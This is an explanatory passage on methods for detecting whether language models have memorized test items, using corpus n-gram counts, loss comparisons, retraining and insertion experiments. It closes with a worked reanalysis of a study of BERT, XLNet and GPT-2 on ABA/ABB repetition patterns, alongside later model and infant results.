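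Some checks fail because they skip part of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of its 450 logic questions shared a 13-gram with one training source. The original script had skipped this source because its developers assumed it was only for evaluation.

Developers can also remove the overlapping text and train again. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* did this for every training row that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, 0.13% of the total. The advantage of its method for selecting training text fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points. Verbatim copying therefore can't explain most of that advantage, though reworded test items might still contribute.

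For a long item, the tester can define the three classes by the longest match. The item is seen if one unbroken match covers at least 80% of its tokens, and unseen if no run of 8 of its tokens occurs in the pretraining data, ignoring standard instructions. Anything in between is undecided. These thresholds are also judgement calls, since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that no single n-gram length defines membership reliably. The tester should record whether the answer appears beside the question.

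## Checking whether the corpus count leaves a trace in the model

A corpus count of 600 puts "two proud parents" among the seen items, but it doesn't show that those occurrences raised the probability the model gives the phrase. Testers could check this directly by training the model again without the phrase, but few can afford to. They can instead compare items with different counts, though items with high counts are often easier to predict for other reasons.

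### Loss and copy counts in six novels

Nik Khah counted sentences from classic novels and also measured the loss that OLMo 2 and Pythia models assign to them. One test used the loss of the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters (1B) to tell training sentences from sentences that don't occur in the corpus. Nik Khah made most of the absent sentences by replacing one word of a sentence from the novels with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", and confirmed that the result had a count of zero.

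The test pairs each training sentence with each sentence absent from the training data. Its score, an AUC, is the share of pairs in which the training sentence has the lower loss. Suppose three training sentences have losses of 2, 3 and 4, and two absent ones have losses of 2.5 and 5. The training sentence has the lower loss in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

| Training sentences | Copies in the corpus | AUC |
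|---|---|---|
| From the middle of a novel | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of a novel | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of a novel | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | Median of 1,192 | 0.83 |

If extra copies lowered the loss, the AUC should rise with the count, but it falls slightly between 1 and 999 copies. The fall is probably noise, since the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The score for famous lines is much higher, but it is based on only twelve lines and ten altered versions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98. People also misquote, parody and discuss famous lines such as the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and a model can learn from all of that. Nik Khah couldn't separate the effect of this material from that of exact copies, because the famous lines are common in both families' corpora.

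### One sentence, two models

A better design removes the differences between sentences. OLMo 2 and Pythia trained on different corpora, so the same sentence can be common in one and rare in the other. Nik Khah measured each sentence's loss in both models and subtracted one from the other. Here are two sentences with invented numbers:

| | Loss in OLMo 2 | Loss in Pythia | Difference | OLMo-mix count ÷ Pile count |
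|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 8 |
| Hard sentence | 4.1 | 3.9 | +0.2 | 0.5 |

Both models' loss is about 2 nats per token higher on the second sentence than on the first, and the subtraction removes that difference. The effects of fluency, length and topic also cancel, as long as they are equal for both models. The remaining differences are small and can be compared with the counts. If exposure matters, the loss difference should correlate negatively with the count ratio.

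The subtraction doesn't remove differences between the model families, so OLMo 2 might predict Melville's prose better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to the number of copies. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion parameters. Randomly shuffling the loss differences within each book produced a correlation at least that strong only 1.6% of the time, so the trace is probably real, but the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variance. For the models with about 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.065, and shuffling matched or exceeded it 6.7% of the time.

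Comparing whole books gave a far stronger correlation, −0.94 for the 7B pair. With only six books, this could reflect either memorization or a difference in how well each model family predicts each author. The correlation was weaker for the 13B pair, at −0.49, whereas memorization normally increases with model size, so Nik Khah leans towards the second explanation.

The within-book result may understate the effect of exposure. Most of the variation in the count ratio was between books, so sentences from the same book differed relatively little in exposure. Exact counts also miss copies with different formatting, and Nik Khah ran the 13B models at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise. The result is good evidence that exact counts in this range barely predict loss, but weaker evidence that the copies had no effect.

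### Comparison sentences can create a false trace

The altered sentences also had a flaw. The original had a lower loss than its altered version in at least 92% of pairs at every model size, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each token of the original about 1.5 times as probable on average. This gap may not reflect memory of the original, because it was about the same whether the original occurred once or several hundred times. At 13B it rose from 0.33 to 0.57 nats across the three bands, but the intervals overlapped.

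The gap probably arises because the author's word fits the sentence better than the substitute. A test that picked the member of each pair with the lower loss would score above 0.9 and appear to detect training text, but it would mostly be detecting good word choice.

For famous lines, by contrast, the gap grew with model size, from 0.55 nats at 1B to 0.79 at 7B and 0.93 at 13B. The lines were the same for all three models, so fame alone can't explain the growth. Memorization is a more plausible cause.

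Nik Khah then changed only the comparison sentences, replacing the altered versions of the famous lines with newly written modern prose. The 1B model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. The modern sentences differed in style and lacked the famous wording that each altered version mostly kept, and either difference could have raised the score.

Testers can easily make the same mistake with behavioural tests. If the seen items come from real text and the tester makes the unseen ones by swapping a word, the seen items may score better just because the original writers chose words that fit.

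The study tests models of up to 13 billion parameters on English sentences from six novels and on twelve famous lines. Much larger models may retain more from the same number of copies.

### Inserting text a known number of times

Nik Khah suggests that inserting texts into pretraining would avoid the problem of fame. Wei, Godbole and colleagues had already done this in *Hubble* (2025). They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They chose the number of copies of each text at random, so easy texts were no more likely than hard ones to be inserted many times.

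Here exposure left a clear trace at low counts, though the number of copies needed depended on what was measured. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on that passage. A stricter test, whether the model reproduces the passage word for word, showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. On three sets of test questions, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy.

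The effect also depends on the size of the corpus. The same number of copies had less effect on nearly every task when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. At four copies per 100 billion tokens, a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, the size of OLMo-mix, would contain 184 copies. Twenty copies in OLMo-mix correspond to less than half a copy in 100 billion tokens. This conversion is rough, because Wei and colleagues tested only two corpus sizes and the effect may not be exactly proportional. But it helps explain why they found a trace at four copies while Nik Khah found almost none at dozens.

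The timing of the copies also matters, and a corpus count doesn't record it. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final 1B model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter produced more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorization in Pythia begins very early in pretraining, and suggests that repeated exposure prevents forgetting. Twenty copies spread across training could therefore have a different effect from twenty copies near the start.

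Winogrande is a test made of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences with different answers. Models trained on some of these sentences did worse on their partners than on unrelated sentences. Training on one half of a pair can evidently lower the score on the other half, which is another reason to look up both in the corpus.

*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, cites the Hubble results to argue that most sequences leave no detectable trace of memorization in large-scale training. It adds that when a model appears to have memorized a sequence after one exposure, it is often reconstructing a template or a frequent pattern. This view fits the results for verbatim recall better than the results for loss and accuracy.

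### When the model completes text that isn't there

A count can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model behaves as if it had memorized a sequence that is absent from its training data. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*:

1. They trained models with GPT-2's design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
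2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6B model did this for 151,598 sequences.
3. They removed those sequences from the training data, using filters of different strictness.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

The table gives the results for the 1.6B model.

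| Text removed | Approximate share of training tokens removed | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40% |
| Passages sharing any 20-gram | 0.6% | 8% |
| Passages sharing any 10-gram | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Passages sharing any 5-gram | 31% | 1.1% |

Near duplicates explain many of the cases that remained after the exact filter. One was the text of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filter removed exact copies, but other pages had the same text without a comma or with "state" in lower case.

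Shorter overlaps explain other cases. Many web pages fill the same template with different names or topics, such as "A selection of articles related to …". A 20-gram filter misses the overlap between two such pages if every stretch of text they share is shorter than 20 tokens. The model can then learn the template from other pages and copy the new topic from the prompt.

The few sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a list of problems numbered in order. A model that can count can continue a numbered list without having seen that particular list. Liu and colleagues found no completions that required more creative generalization than continuing such patterns.

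The 40% applies only to text that the first model could already recite, which is probably more repetitive than average, so it isn't the share of all text missing from a corpus that a model can recite. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can construct training data that shares no long n-gram with a text but still makes a model complete it.

These results mean that a count of zero doesn't guarantee that an item is unfamiliar to the model. Searching for variants in spelling and punctuation catches the simplest near duplicates, but templates are harder to catch. If a corpus contains thousands of phrases like "three happy customers" and "three happy children", a model may have learned "three happy" plus a plural noun as a template. It could then handle "three happy plumbers" without having learned a general grammatical rule about number words.

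### Changing the training data and retraining

Deleting or adding training text and then retraining the model is the strongest test of whether exposure caused a response. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, but *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeats only a short stretch of training. It requires an open model with checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and the exact training data in its original order.

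They applied it to OLMo 2 models and facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris". They found facts that a model had learned between two consecutive checkpoints. They then went back to the earlier checkpoint, replaced documents that contained both terms, here "France" and "Paris", with unrelated ones, and repeated the training up to the later checkpoint. They ran each version five times, because even repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different models.

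Removing documents in which the two terms of a chosen fact occur together lowered accuracy on that fact but barely changed accuracy on other facts. Moving such documents earlier in training made the model learn the chosen facts sooner. This is causal evidence that these documents help a model learn the connection between the terms.

But the documents were only part of the cause. Without them, accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Only replacing every document that mentioned either term, 17% to 44% of those in the stretch, prevented the learning completely. The model may have learned part of each fact from earlier documents, or pieced it together from documents that mention only one of the terms.

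Nadkarni and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, which often have no obvious pair of terms to search for. They used a standard keyword search to find documents that resembled each question, and replaced those documents. The 1B model's accuracy on the chosen questions from SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 90% to 48%. On MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, it fell less, from 90% to 76%. Searching for shared words can therefore find documents that affect the model's answers, but how well this works varies a lot between tests.

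All these experiments covered short stretches early in pretraining, 500 steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model. They can't show how much of the effect would have lasted until the end.

This method is hard to use on probe items because a stretch of training contains almost no copies to remove. If "two proud parents" occurs 600 times in a trillion tokens, a stretch of a billion tokens contains 0.6 occurrences on average. Adding copies is more practical. A tester could insert a random half of the unseen items into a stretch of training, then compare the model's responses to those items with its responses to the rest. This would show the effect of the added copies at that point in training, but not the effect of the copies already in the corpus.

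### PMI computed from the model

Other methods look for a trace of exposure in a finished model, without any retraining. One of them has the same form as PMI. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training sequence into a prefix and a suffix and compute

P(suffix given prefix) / P(suffix)

In the PMI of a prefix and its suffix, the probability of the whole sequence is P(prefix) times P(suffix given prefix). P(prefix) then cancels, leaving the logarithm of the ratio above. Unlike in ordinary PMI, the probabilities come from the model instead of corpus counts.

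The model gives the numerator directly. For the denominator, Tiwari and colleagues prompt the model with 5,000 random prefixes from its training data and average the probabilities it assigns to the suffix after each. They count a sequence as memorized only if the numerator and the ratio are both high. Requiring a high ratio excludes suffixes the model would produce after almost any prefix.

In the invented example, the model gives "parents" a probability of 1/8 after "two proud". Suppose its average probability after random prefixes is 1/5,000. The ratio is then 625, or 9.3 bits, compared with 150, or 7.2 bits, from the corpus counts for the same split. The association between "two proud" and "parents" is therefore stronger in the model than in the corpus counts.

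A higher probability for "parents" after "two proud" than after a random prefix wouldn't prove that the model memorized "two proud parents". A learned rule that number words call for plural nouns would have the same effect. For a grammar test, a better baseline would be the average probability of "parents" after other number words and adjectives, such as "three tired" and "four elderly".

Tiwari and colleagues applied their measure to LLaMA and OPT models. They found that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that older methods would have called memorized did not meet the condition on the ratio. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of only 3.0, while a line of markup ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had one of 4,052. In another set of sequences, all of which occur exactly once in the Pile, about 40% failed. Evidently, a model can reproduce a sequence that appeared once in its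 training data without having memorized it, because the continuation is common.

To validate the measure, they took 50 phrases from Wikipedia text and retrained a small GPT-2 model without each one. The drop in the phrase's log probability correlated at 0.71 with the logarithm of the ratio. This is encouraging, but 50 phrases in one small model is a limited check. The denominator is also hard to estimate for rare suffixes. If a suffix is likely only in unusual contexts, 5,000 random prefixes may include none of those contexts, making the ratio too high.

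### Predicting frequency from the model's internal representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for traces of pretraining frequency inside the model. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it gets from the musician to the instrument through many layers of computation. For some kinds of facts, a single linear formula approximates that whole step, and the same formula works for other musicians. They measured how well such a formula worked for 25 kinds of facts.

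The formula worked better when the two terms of a relation occurred together more often in the pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.82. It worked almost perfectly when the average number of joint occurrences was above about 1,100 in GPT-J, 2,000 in OLMo 7B and 4,400 in OLMo 1B.

They then did the reverse, using how well the formula worked to predict how often a term, such as "trumpet", occurred in the training text. On kinds of facts it had not been fitted to, the predictor came within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Predictions based only on the model's output probabilities and accuracy were little better than guessing the average. A predictor fitted on OLMo also worked on GPT-J, with 65% of estimates within a factor of ten, so the method could roughly estimate term frequencies for models whose training data is secret.

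This method can't replace a corpus count for probe items. Its predictions of how often two terms occur together were barely better than the baseline, and some errors were very large. For example, "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the method predicted 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. The method also needs a factual relation, which a phrase like "two proud parents" doesn't express.

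### Why a short phrase may behave differently from a sentence

Most evidence on exact copies comes from sentences or longer passages, while behavioural tests often use phrases of two to five words. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) cover both lengths in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They computed Pythia 12B's loss on each token of 5,000 documents held out from training. For each length n, they compared tokens that completed an n-gram found in the training text with tokens that completed a new n-gram whose first n − 1 tokens did occur there. At every length, the loss was lower on tokens that completed an n-gram from the training text, and lower still when that n-gram occurred there more often.

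Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these n-grams may be easier for other reasons, but doubt that this matters much. It may matter more than they think, because a model that had learned grammar and meaning would also favor frequent continuations, which are what people usually write. Long n-grams pose a further problem because 13.6% of the held-out documents shared a run of 100 tokens with the training text and may be partial copies.

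Still, there is good reason to expect frequency to matter more for a short phrase than for a long sentence. Training on next-token prediction directly rewards a model for learning which words tend to follow a short context. Given only "two proud", the model's best estimate of the probability that "parents" comes next would be the corpus frequency, 600 out of 20,000, or 3%. Near the end of a 15-word sentence, grammar and topic already narrow down the next word, so knowing the exact sentence helps less.

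A short phrase also occurs in many different contexts, so the model can learn it independently of any one document, while a sentence from a novel nearly always follows the same sentence. Averaging the loss over a whole sentence can also hide an effect on one or two words, which measuring the surprisal of "parents" alone would detect.

This evidence mostly supports an effect for common short phrases. A trigram that occurs 20 times in a trillion tokens is one of thousands of similar trigrams, and the model's response to it probably depends more on those trigrams and on its parts than on its own count. The frequency of single words can also matter. Merrill and colleagues note that "is" occurs about 140 million times in the Pile and "are" about 29 million times, so a test of subject-verb agreement that compares the two may favor "is" regardless of the subject.

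The effect also depends on the task, so a trace found with one kind of test may be absent from another. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer appear in the same document of the Pile, and correlated these counts with Pythia's probabilities. The relationship was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for MMLU and not significant for translation.

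### What a count of 20 supports

The minimum of 20 limits the sampling error of PMI and is separate from the number of copies needed to change a model's behavior. In the experiments above, that number ranged from one for some test questions to perhaps a thousand for sentences from literature, and it varied with model and corpus size.

A count of 20 from a search of the model's own training data supports the claim that the sequence occurs there at least 20 times, but not that the model has memorized it or recognizes it. Nor does it show that 20 occurrences are too few to affect the model. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo 7B, given five examples in the prompt, named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. This doesn't prove that the model learned the answers from those occurrences, but it makes it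 hard to defend a general rule that 20 is too few.

If exposure to a test's items left a trace in the model, surprisal should fall as the corpus count rises among the seen items, after adjusting for length and for the counts of each item's words and word pairs. It's best to measure the items' surprisal in ordinary sentences, because measuring it in the test itself would mean the check and the test result share the same numbers. If surprisal doesn't fall, "seen" should mean only that the item is in the corpus, and equal scores on seen and unseen items are weak evidence that the model learned a rule. If surprisal does fall, exposure may be the cause, but so may anything else that makes common phrases easy to predict. Only adding or removing copies of the items at random in the pretraining data can separate these explanations.

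## A full example: repetition patterns in BERT, XLNet and GPT-2

In 2022, Thoma and Roth tested whether the language models BERT, XLNet and GPT-2 could pick up a simple repetition pattern, as infants apparently can. They used counts and PMI to choose familiar test items, ran the same test with random ones, and published enough numbers for a reader to redo the analysis. XLNet is a 2019 model that learned to predict the tokens of a text in shuffled order.

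### The infant experiments

Psychologists reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants can learn a rule such as "the third syllable repeats the first". In the first of their three experiments, described in *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), infants listened to two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Some heard the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga") and others ABB ("ga ti ti"). All then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Of the 16 infants, 15 listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, and the average difference was 40%. Because the syllables were new, the infants could not have told the patterns apart by learning which syllable usually followed which.

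The second experiment ruled out cues from the kinds of consonants in the syllables, and again 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the new pattern. But the infants might have noticed only that ABB contains a doubled syllable and ABA doesn't. The third experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants listened longer to the new pattern.

### From syllables to tokens

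Thoma and Roth replaced the syllables with tokens drawn at random from each model's vocabulary. If the A tokens are "river" and "shrill" and the B tokens are "hue" and "rt", they make four AAB trigrams, such as "river river hue". The primes contain each trigram four times, in random order, with a period after each one. The probe items use four new A tokens and four new B tokens, which make 16 trigrams per pattern. Thoma and Roth also added ABC probes, which have no repetition.

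They scored each probe by adding the surprisals of its second and third tokens:

score = −log₂ P(second token, given the primes and the first token) − log₂ P(third token, given the primes and the first two tokens)

With invented probabilities of 1/1,024 and 1/64, the score would be 10 + 6 = 16 bits. The score excludes the first token because no pattern predicts which token a trigram starts with.

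Each published score is the average of 12,288 measurements (16 probes × 256 priming sequences × 3 runs). With that many random tokens, a few odd ones hardly affect the average. All the patterns use the same sets of tokens, so the comparison between them is fair. A model that had picked up the pattern of the primes should give its lowest score to probes with the same pattern.

### Choosing the seen trigrams

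None of the models behaved that way. Thoma and Roth wondered whether the models might do better with trigrams that appeared in their training data, so they searched training text for trigrams with repeated tokens. For BERT and XLNet, they searched BooksCorpus, a collection of books that was part of both models' training data. For GPT-2, they searched a third of OpenWebText.

They discarded trigrams that occurred fewer than 20 times (about 60 times in all of OpenWebText, for GPT-2). They ranked the rest by the simple PMI formula for trigrams and took the top 32. They then used these "seen" trigrams as primes, as probes or as both, which added three conditions to the original one.

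The table gives all of GPT-2's scores in bits. Each row is a pattern of primes and each column a pattern of probes.

| Condition | Primes | AAB probes | ABA probes | ABB probes | ABC probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random primes, random probes | AAB | 57.65 | 57.62 | 57.53 | 57.71 |
| | ABA | 57.72 | 57.69 | 57.60 | 57.77 |
| | ABB | 57.66 | 57.63 | 57.54 | 57.72 |
| Seen primes, random probes | AAB | 57.09 | 57.07 | 57.04 | 57.20 |
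| | ABA | 57.30 | 57.28 | 57.23 | 57.34 |
| | ABB | 56.13 | 56.13 | 56.08 | 56.20 |
| Random primes, seen probes | AAB | 45.07 | 46.29 | 46.82 | – |
| | ABA | 45.12 | 46.34 | 46.87 | – |
| | ABB | 45.06 | 46.30 | 46.82 | – |
| Seen primes, seen probes | AAB | 42.70 | 44.59 | 44.87 | – |
| | ABA | 43.45 | 45.03 | 45.37 | – |
| | ABB | 42.05 | 43.70 | 43.94 | – |

### Seen probes matter far more than matching primes

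After random AAB primes, GPT-2's score for AAB probes falls from 57.65 bits to 45.07 when the probes are seen trigrams instead of random ones. Changing the pattern of the primes moves the score of the seen AAB probes by at most 0.06 bits. The other two models show the same imbalance:

| Model | Random AAB probes | Seen AAB probes | Difference | Largest change in the seen probes' score from changing the primes |
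|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.24 | 44.67 | 28.57 | 0.81 |
| XLNet | 40.61 | 33.48 | 7.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 57.65 | 45.07 | 12.58 | 0.06 |

The first two columns of scores are for random AAB primes, and the last column compares all three patterns of random primes.

Even the small changes in the last column may have nothing to do with the pattern. For example, BERT's score for seen AAB probes is lowest after ABA primes, which don't match. To isolate the effect of matching, we can average the three scores where primes and probes share a pattern and subtract the average of the six where they differ. Every pattern has the same weight in both averages, so a general preference for one kind of prime or probe cancels out. A model that follows the primes should get a clearly negative difference.

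| Primes | Probes | BERT | XLNet | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Seen | Random | −0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Random | Seen | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Seen | Seen | +0.50 | −0.93 | −0.12 |

With random primes, matching makes almost no difference. With seen primes, the values are larger but have no consistent direction, since XLNet's −0.93 is in the expected direction and BERT's +0.50 in the same condition is in the opposite one. Seen primes also contain different words for each pattern, so the words may have affected some probes more than others.

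### What a tester who ignored familiarity would have concluded

Testers often ask which probe gets the lowest score. There are 36 rows of scores, from three models, three prime patterns and four conditions. ABB has the lowest score in 17 of the 18 rows with random probes, and AAB has the lowest in 14 of the 18 rows with seen probes. The pattern that matches the primes has the lowest score in 11 of the 36 rows, compared with an average of 12 if one of the three patterns were picked at random.

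When the probes came from ordinary text and followed AAB primes, GPT-2's score for AAB probes was 1.2 bits lower than for ABA and about 1.8 bits lower than for ABB. The differences were almost identical after ABB primes. A tester who used only ordinary-text probes and AAB primes might have reported that GPT-2 had learned the AAB pattern, while one who used only random probes and ABB primes would have concluded that it had learned ABB.

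The mistake would have been much larger if only the matching probes had been seen in pretraining. After AAB primes, seen AAB probes score about 12.5 bits lower than random ABB probes. That difference would look like overwhelming evidence for a rule, although the primes contributed almost nothing to it.

Thoma and Roth avoided these mistakes by testing every probe pattern after every prime pattern. With that balanced design, a tester can detect that the rule is missing without looking up any trigrams. The corpus counts instead show that the models' preference among patterns depends on where the probes come from.

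### Problems with the seen trigrams

The shift from ABB to AAB is hard to interpret because each pattern's seen trigrams almost certainly contain different words. "Very very good" is a common phrase and "very good very" isn't, so we can't get the top ABA trigrams just by rearranging the words in the top AAB trigrams. The AAB probes may score lowest because of their words.

The drop of 12.6 bits from random to seen probes has the same weakness. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary include many rare words and word fragments, so the random probes differ from the seen trigrams in the frequency of their tokens and pairs, as well as of the whole trigram. A better comparison would recombine seen trigrams. For example, a tester could combine "very very good" and "far far away" into "very very away" and check that its count is zero. The new phrase uses the same tokens and doubled pair, but it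 also makes less sense.

Selecting by PMI adds another bias because the simple formula ranks frequently doubled tokens too high. The second A is also one of the two tokens in the score, so the ranking favors AAB trigrams in which this token is easy to predict. Thoma and Roth report no minimum number of documents per trigram, so a few repetitive pages could have supplied some of the top 32. The top-ranked trigrams are extreme cases and a poor guide to an item with 20 occurrences and a modest PMI.

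There were no seen ABC probes. Such probes, ordinary phrases without repetition, would have shown how much the score falls for any familiar trigram and whether repetition lowers it further.

The seen primes are also more varied than the random ones. A random priming sequence repeats four trigrams four times each, while every trigram in a seen sequence is different. Thoma and Roth did this to make the pattern easier to recognize. But either the familiarity of the primes or their variety could explain why BERT's score for random AAB probes after AAB primes falls from 73.24 to 56.98 bits.

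The choice of corpus is probably a smaller problem, even though neither corpus is the complete training text of any of the three models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion AAB trigrams, so nearly all the random ones must be absent from any of these corpora or extremely rare. A more accurate count would therefore change few labels.

### Scores worse than a blind guess

The size of the scores is a more serious concern. A program that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would score 31.2 bits on two tokens. For BERT and XLNet, whose vocabularies have a little over 30,000 tokens, it would score about 30 bits. Every average in the study is higher than that, even for seen probes.

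The corpus count gives another check. If a trigram occurs at least 20 times in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the probability that its second and third tokens follow its first is at least 20 in 10 billion. Their total surprisal, estimated from the corpus alone, is therefore at most 29 bits. GPT-2's average for seen AAB probes after random primes is 45 bits.

A model can do worse than a blind guess if it confidently predicts the wrong token. After a priming sequence that repeats the same four tokens, it may predict those tokens again and give new ones very low probabilities. BERT's lower scores after more varied primes fit this explanation. GPT-2's scores fit it less well because they barely fell.

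It is also odd that GPT-2's scores for random ABB and ABC probes differ by less than 0.2 bits. In ABB, the third token repeats the one just before it, which should make it much easier to predict. An error in reading out the probabilities is another possible explanation, and the published averages can't confirm it or rule it out. Until someone checks this, GPT-2's scores are weak evidence about whether it can follow a pattern.

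### What Thoma and Roth concluded

Thoma and Roth concluded that the three models' handling of repetition patterns was "clearly not human-like", but added that their findings did not permit definitive conclusions. The models might have the ability but not use it in this kind of task. They also suggested that a model trained mostly on English might have little use for it, since repetition rules matter more in the grammar of many other languages.

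They also suggested that the models were too small. In an informal trial, they gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, three ABA examples made of short syllables and the first two syllables of a fourth. It completed the pattern correctly, then produced more correct examples. Smaller models on the same website failed.

Thoma and Roth say their GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, but they loaded it as "gpt2", which is the name of the smallest version, with about 124 million. GPT-3 is therefore more than a thousand times larger than the model they used, which makes their suggestion more plausible.

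### Later tests with larger models

Larger models can follow these patterns. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples of ABA or ABB and the first two tokens of a third. The examples used random English tokens, and no two examples shared a token. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of 2,000 prompts.

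They then looked for which of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, were responsible. When they copied the output of individual heads from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, some heads pushed the model towards the answer that ABB would require. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero, while disabling other heads had no such effect until almost all were disabled. This is much stronger evidence of a general procedure than a correct answer alone, but the procedure is not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still carried some information about which tokens were in the prompt.

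Much smaller models can do it too if they get enough examples. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested three models on the same task, and found these accuracies after a single example:

| Model | Parameters | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 2 billion | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 4 billion | 27% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 60% | 67% |

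Gemma's overall accuracy reached 93% with four examples and 99% with ten. ABB was easier than ABA for all three models at first, so a tester who used only one example of ABB would have overestimated how well the models handled repetition patterns in general.

Wessel also copied the outputs of attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. Copying the outputs of the heads that identify the pattern raised Llama's accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, whether the two prompts shared tokens or had entirely different ones. Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% to 71% with shared tokens and to 54% with different ones. The signal that carries the pattern therefore seems almost independent of the tokens in Llama but partly tied to them in Gemma.

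Using random tokens prevents a model from relying on memorized sequences, but its familiarity with individual tokens can still affect the result. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested the simpler skill of copying a sequence of random tokens from earlier in the prompt. With ten-token sequences, Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more succeeded at least 98% of the time, the 160-million-parameter model 52%, and the three smallest at most 5%. The smallest GPT-2 is between the 160-million-parameter model and those three in size, so it may have struggled even to copy, let alone to apply a pattern to new tokens.

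Accuracy was lower for tokens that came later in the tokenizer's list. Niu and colleagues use that position as a rough measure of rarity, because tokenizers of this kind add the most common combinations first. The correlation between position and accuracy was about −0.7 for several of the larger models. Niu and colleagues didn't count the tokens in the training text, and later tokens may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that Thoma and Roth made their test harder by drawing tokens from the whole vocabulary.

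*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) controls for token identity more directly by building each pattern from two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, ABBA appears as both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Anything in the model that distinguishes ABBA from other patterns in both vocabularies can't depend on particular words.

Training a model from scratch guarantees that the test words are new. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, generated 10,000 words of random letters, trained small BERT-like models on sentences made from half of them, and tested the models on the other half. The rule was that three words repeat with the first two swapped, as in ABC BAC. After ten passes through the data, the models showed no learning from 1,000 sentences and some from 2,000. This design needs no corpus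 lookup, although fragments of the test words may occur in the training words. The experiment measures what a model learns in training, so it can't replace a test of what a model learns from a prompt.

These results limit Thoma and Roth's conclusion to their three models and their test. They don't explain the original failure, because the later tests changed several things at once. The models were larger, each example had fresh tokens, and the researchers scored only the third token, the one the pattern determines. Running the newer prompts on the original three models would show how much of the failure was due to the test.

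### Doubts about the infants

The human evidence has also become less certain. Visser and colleagues report on 30 laboratories that tested infants aged 5 to 12 months on ABA and ABB patterns. Among the 650 infants in the main analysis, listening times for the old and the new pattern did not differ reliably, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect. Age, method and exposure to several languages made no significant difference.

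Earlier evidence was already mixed. An analysis of 91 studies had found an average effect about a quarter the size of the original ones. In *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) then closely repeated the 1999 work at several centres and also found no reliable preference.

Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, retested infants from one of the 30 laboratories six months later. On a score where 0.5 means no preference, the infants averaged 0.499 the first time and 0.506 the second. The researchers suggest that infants may not reliably learn such patterns under these conditions, or that listening times may be too crude to show that they do. Similarly, BERT, XLNet and GPT-2 may have been unable to follow the patterns, or the test may have failed to detect that they could.

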